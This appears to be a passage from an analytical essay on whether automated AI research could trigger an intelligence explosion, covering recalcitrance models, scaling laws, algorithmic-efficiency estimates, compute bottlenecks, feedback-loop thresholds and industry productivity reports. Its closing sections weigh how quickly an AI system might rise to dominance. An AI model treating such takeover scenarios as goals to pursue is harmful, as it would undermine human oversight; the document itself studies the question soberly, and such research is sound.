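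### Three curves from the same start

Suppose a system's intelligence, I, starts at 1. Optimisation power is I + 1, where I is the system's own contribution and 1 is its developers'. Recalcitrance starts at 10, so intelligence at first grows by 2/10, or 0.2 units a year.

If recalcitrance stays at 10, the equation is

dI/dt = (I + 1)/10

Its solution is I = 2e^(t/10) − 1, which is exponential growth. This is the explosion in Bostrom's argument.

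Benthall objects that recalcitrance may rise, because a system will find the easy improvements first. If it rises in a straight line, for example as I + 9, the equation becomes

dI/dt = (I + 1)/(I + 9)

As I grows, the 1 and the 9 matter less, and the rate approaches one unit a year, so intelligence keeps growing but doesn't explode.

Recalcitrance could also fall, if each improvement made the next one easier to find. If it falls as 20/(I + 1), the solution is I = 20/(10 − t) − 1, which becomes infinite after ten years. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that I always becomes infinite in a finite time when the rate of improvement is at least a × I^p, with a > 0 and p > 1. If the rate grows no faster than in proportion to I, I remains finite at all times. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, the equation in the example must stop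 being accurate before the ten years are up.

| Year | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance rising | Recalcitrance falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 19 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 8.5 | – |
| 100 | 44,000 | 72 | – |

After a year the three curves are almost identical, and after five years the first two still are. After a century, the first is about 600 times as high as the second. Predicted long-run growth therefore depends heavily on the choice of recalcitrance, and early measurements provide little evidence about which choice is right.

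Even if efficiency grew exponentially, foresight might not. In chaotic systems, the forecast horizon would grow linearly at best, and it could stop at a finite limit like the one Lorenz proposed.

### Why AI research needs experiments

For an AI system, recalcitrance depends largely on how AI research works. A researcher, human or AI, often can't tell if an idea is good without training a model. Training adjusts up to billions of numbers over many thousands of successive steps, and, as with Rule 30, nobody knows a general shortcut to the result.

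Thought can't fully replace the compute used in experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of its models and 90% went to experiments.

Researchers save compute by testing ideas on small models and predicting what would happen in a large one. To do this they use a *scaling law*, a formula that relates a model's error to the compute used to train it:

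L = E + k × C^(−a)

L is the model's average error in predicting text, and E is the part of that error that training cannot remove. C is the training compute, and researchers fit k and a to the results of small runs. A scaling law is a coarse description because it replaces all the values inside the model with a single number.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the exponent a was about 0.093, so ten times the compute removed 19% of the avoidable error. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had found an exponent of 0.154, which means a 30% reduction, but they used different text and divided it into tokens differently.

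### Where scaling laws succeed and fail

Some forecasts of this kind have been very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error on a collection of code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success rate on some programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. OpenAI reported these results itself, and companies have less reason to publish forecasts that failed. It also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, larger models had been doing worse on one test, but GPT-4 did much better.

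A scaling law that fits small models well can also give wrong predictions for large ones. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that Kaplan's allocation wasted little compute at the sizes he had tested, but that correcting it reduced the compute needed at the scale of 2023's models by a factor of 3.7.

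New methods cause a similar problem, because their advantage can depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. A researcher who tested both only at a small scale would have underestimated the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small models and better in large ones, in which case a researcher who tested only small models would reject them.

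A researcher can choose between two methods by testing them on small models, as long as the methods would rank in the same order on large ones. The small models don't have to predict anything else about the large models, but the only sure way to check the ranking is to train the large models.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. It is the main way a system could improve on fixed compute, but estimates of its speed differ widely. The best-known comes from Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who found in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level was falling about threefold each year. Cunningham and colleagues collect several others:

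| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | main training on text, 2012–2023, reconstructed from experiments | 2.1 times |
| Training to the level of GPT-2 | a fixed, low level of performance, 2019–2026 | 2.5 times (700 times in all) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | main training on text | 3 times |
| Parker Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | all stages of development | 3.5 times |
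| Ho, 2026 | all stages of development | 10 times |

The lowest figure, a gain of 2.1 times a year, compounds to about ninefold over three years. The highest, ten times a year, compounds to a thousandfold over the same period.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of this progress depended on growing compute. The estimate from 2024 implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations in small models, the combined gain was less than tenfold, or less than a hundredfold with generous allowances for innovations they hadn't tested. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain only by extrapolating to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the switch to transformers and the correction of Kaplan's recipe.

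Their own figure is a long extrapolation, since none of the models they trained for the scaling comparison had more than 29 million parameters. They note that it is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled, which few people have studied. The small-scale result is more reliable. A laboratory that had never increased its compute would have gained far less from the same ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this dependence, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency gains stop helping once efficiency equals compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further has no effect until the developer buys more compute.

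They also give a reason to doubt that progress would stop there. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well with a fixed amount, as university researchers already do.

### Can researchers replace compute?

If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, a company could have thousands of times as many researchers but the same number of chips for experiments. How much this would help depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, scarce compute eventually limits progress, however many researchers are added.

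Suppose researchers and compute contribute equally at first, and the number of researchers then rises a thousandfold. With an elasticity of 2.58, total research effort rises about 330-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 it almost doubles, and with an elasticity of zero it doesn't rise.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If researchers and compute can replace each other, companies should shift towards whichever becomes relatively cheaper. The two estimates contradict each other:

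- In the first, the inputs are researchers and raw compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee. The elasticity comes out at 2.58, so the two replace each other easily.
- In the second, the inputs are researchers and experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as raw compute got cheaper. Companies did not replace experiments with people, and the elasticity comes out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

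How fast capability could grow on fixed computing power depends on whether a useful experiment needs a fixed amount of compute or an amount that grows with the largest models. If the amount grows, Whitfill and Wu conclude that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is implausible. It would require ideas to become easier to find as research advances, and if they did, a fixed team of humans could already have set off an explosion.

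Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line. They also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. An incorrect ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. You's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, though the two sources may define research compute differently.

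*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds mixed evidence on compute and notes that nobody has established whether experiments must get larger as the largest models do.

Better foresight could loosen this limit. If researchers can predict the result of a large run from one a thousandth of the size, they can test a thousand ideas with the compute of a single large run. Whitfill and Wu treat this ratio as fixed, so it does not affect their conclusion. An AI system that learned to predict from smaller and smaller runs would keep raising the ratio and need less compute to test each idea. Nobody has measured whether AI systems are improving at this.

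### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or compute. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, which makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort. Progress accelerates if doubling research effort leads to more than another doubling, and slows down if it leads to less.

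They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and put rough numbers on each link:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year, so doubling research effort doubles efficiency.
2. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. For 4.5 points to double research effort again, each point has to increase it by about 15%.

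To estimate the actual increase, they compared two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that using Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by 9%. Doubling research effort would then multiply productivity by only about 1.5, and the process would fade. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive over those 16 points.

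Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The result is also sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. In the most optimistic estimate in the table, efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, doubling research effort then adds 9.4 points. At 9% a point, that more than doubles research effort again, so the process accelerates instead of fading.

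Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of improvement that the index combines. AI systems can become able to do more kinds of research task, and they can do more work with the same compute on tasks they can already do. Neither is enough alone, because with only efficiency gains the tasks that still needed people would take up nearly all the time, and with only new abilities the same compute would have to cover more work.

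For each kind, Tadepalli estimates how many doublings result from one doubling of cumulative research. Both numbers must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The estimate for the range of tasks is well above 1, at 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22), while the estimate for efficiency is barely above it, at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

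This model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it can't show whether either would be a bottleneck. It also measures research input by the number of staff, which attributes to staff progress that growing compute helped produce. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If compute made up half of research input, the efficiency figure would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9, just below the threshold.

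### What AI companies report

Most of the direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude's research decisions with people's, and its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months, but this measures how much OpenAI uses these systems rather than how much faster its research became.

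People's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the experiment shows how wrong such estimates can be. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, much less than Anthropic's engineers reported.

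Anthropic has also divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. By these ratings, which Anthropic made partly with its own models, Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Yet in September Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

The two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the work would be finished only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to eliminate half the total time. Tadepalli points out that Anthropic has published only the totals, not the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the totals.

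METR has tested AI agents on the real research problem of training a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

All this progress happened while developers were increasing the compute used to train notable models by four to five times a year, as they have since 2010. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. It measures how much work a system can do, not how far ahead it can predict. Whitfill and colleagues attribute 46% of the growth to better algorithms and the rest to compute. If algorithms had improved at the same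 pace on fixed compute, each doubling would have taken about 285 days. They would probably have improved more slowly, making each doubling take longer, because developers found them through experiments on a growing supply of compute.

### How long each round takes

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the feedback loop to an epidemic. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev defines a similar reproduction number for AI research:

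R = (share of the gain that reaches the next system × boost to research) / rate at which research gets harder

Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development if R is above 1, and to a smaller one if R is below 1. R does not depend on how fast research is going, so a company can make rapid progress with R below 1 by spending more on people and compute, and R can rise above 1 well before anyone notices an acceleration.

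Improvements shared between companies also count toward R. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.6 from its own improvements and gains another 0.6 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 1.2.

Even when R is above 1, each round takes time, because developers have to build, train and test a new system before it can help with research. The extra gain can't grow faster than R-fold per round, however much research they do at once. With an R of 2 and six months per round, the gain doubles every six months at best. For it to double every week with rounds of the same length, R would have to be 2^26, or about 67 million.

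The acceleration may also stop. Suppose research gets harder as a system approaches the limit of its general design, doubling in difficulty by the halfway point. If R starts at 1.5, it falls below 1 a third of the way to the limit. A new design could start the process again. Cunningham and colleagues also expect such spurts, because some improvements have low limits. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

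### Days or weeks?

This evidence doesn't rule out a rise to dominance within days or weeks, which Sotala's 2016 preprint called plausible. The estimates come from systems that people largely built and improved, and the reproduction number could change as AI systems take over more of the work. Slow progress so far is also weak evidence against such a fast rise. In the example where recalcitrance falls, the first doubling of optimisation power takes five years, but each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the eighth takes two weeks.

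But a rise that fast on fixed compute would require several things at once. The system would have to find large improvements that it could test on small models, since training a leading model usually takes weeks or months. Each improvement would have to start helping with research within days. Changes to a system's tools or to the software that runs it can help that quickly, but some of them can produce only limited gains. The gains would also have to be far larger than any reported so far. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient in a year, research would have to go 52 times as fast to achieve that in a week, and Anthropic's engineers claimed only a fourfold gain in their own productivity.

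Forecasters surveyed in 2025 thought even a much smaller acceleration was unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. On present evidence, an acceleration over months or years is a serious possibility, but one within days or weeks depends on conditions that nobody has observed.

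Research ability could rise quickly without foresight improving as fast. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from broad ones useful in the wider economy. They think the narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate first, because a computer can check the results quickly. Better predictions of how patients will respond to a drug, or voters to a tax, would often still have to wait for new data.
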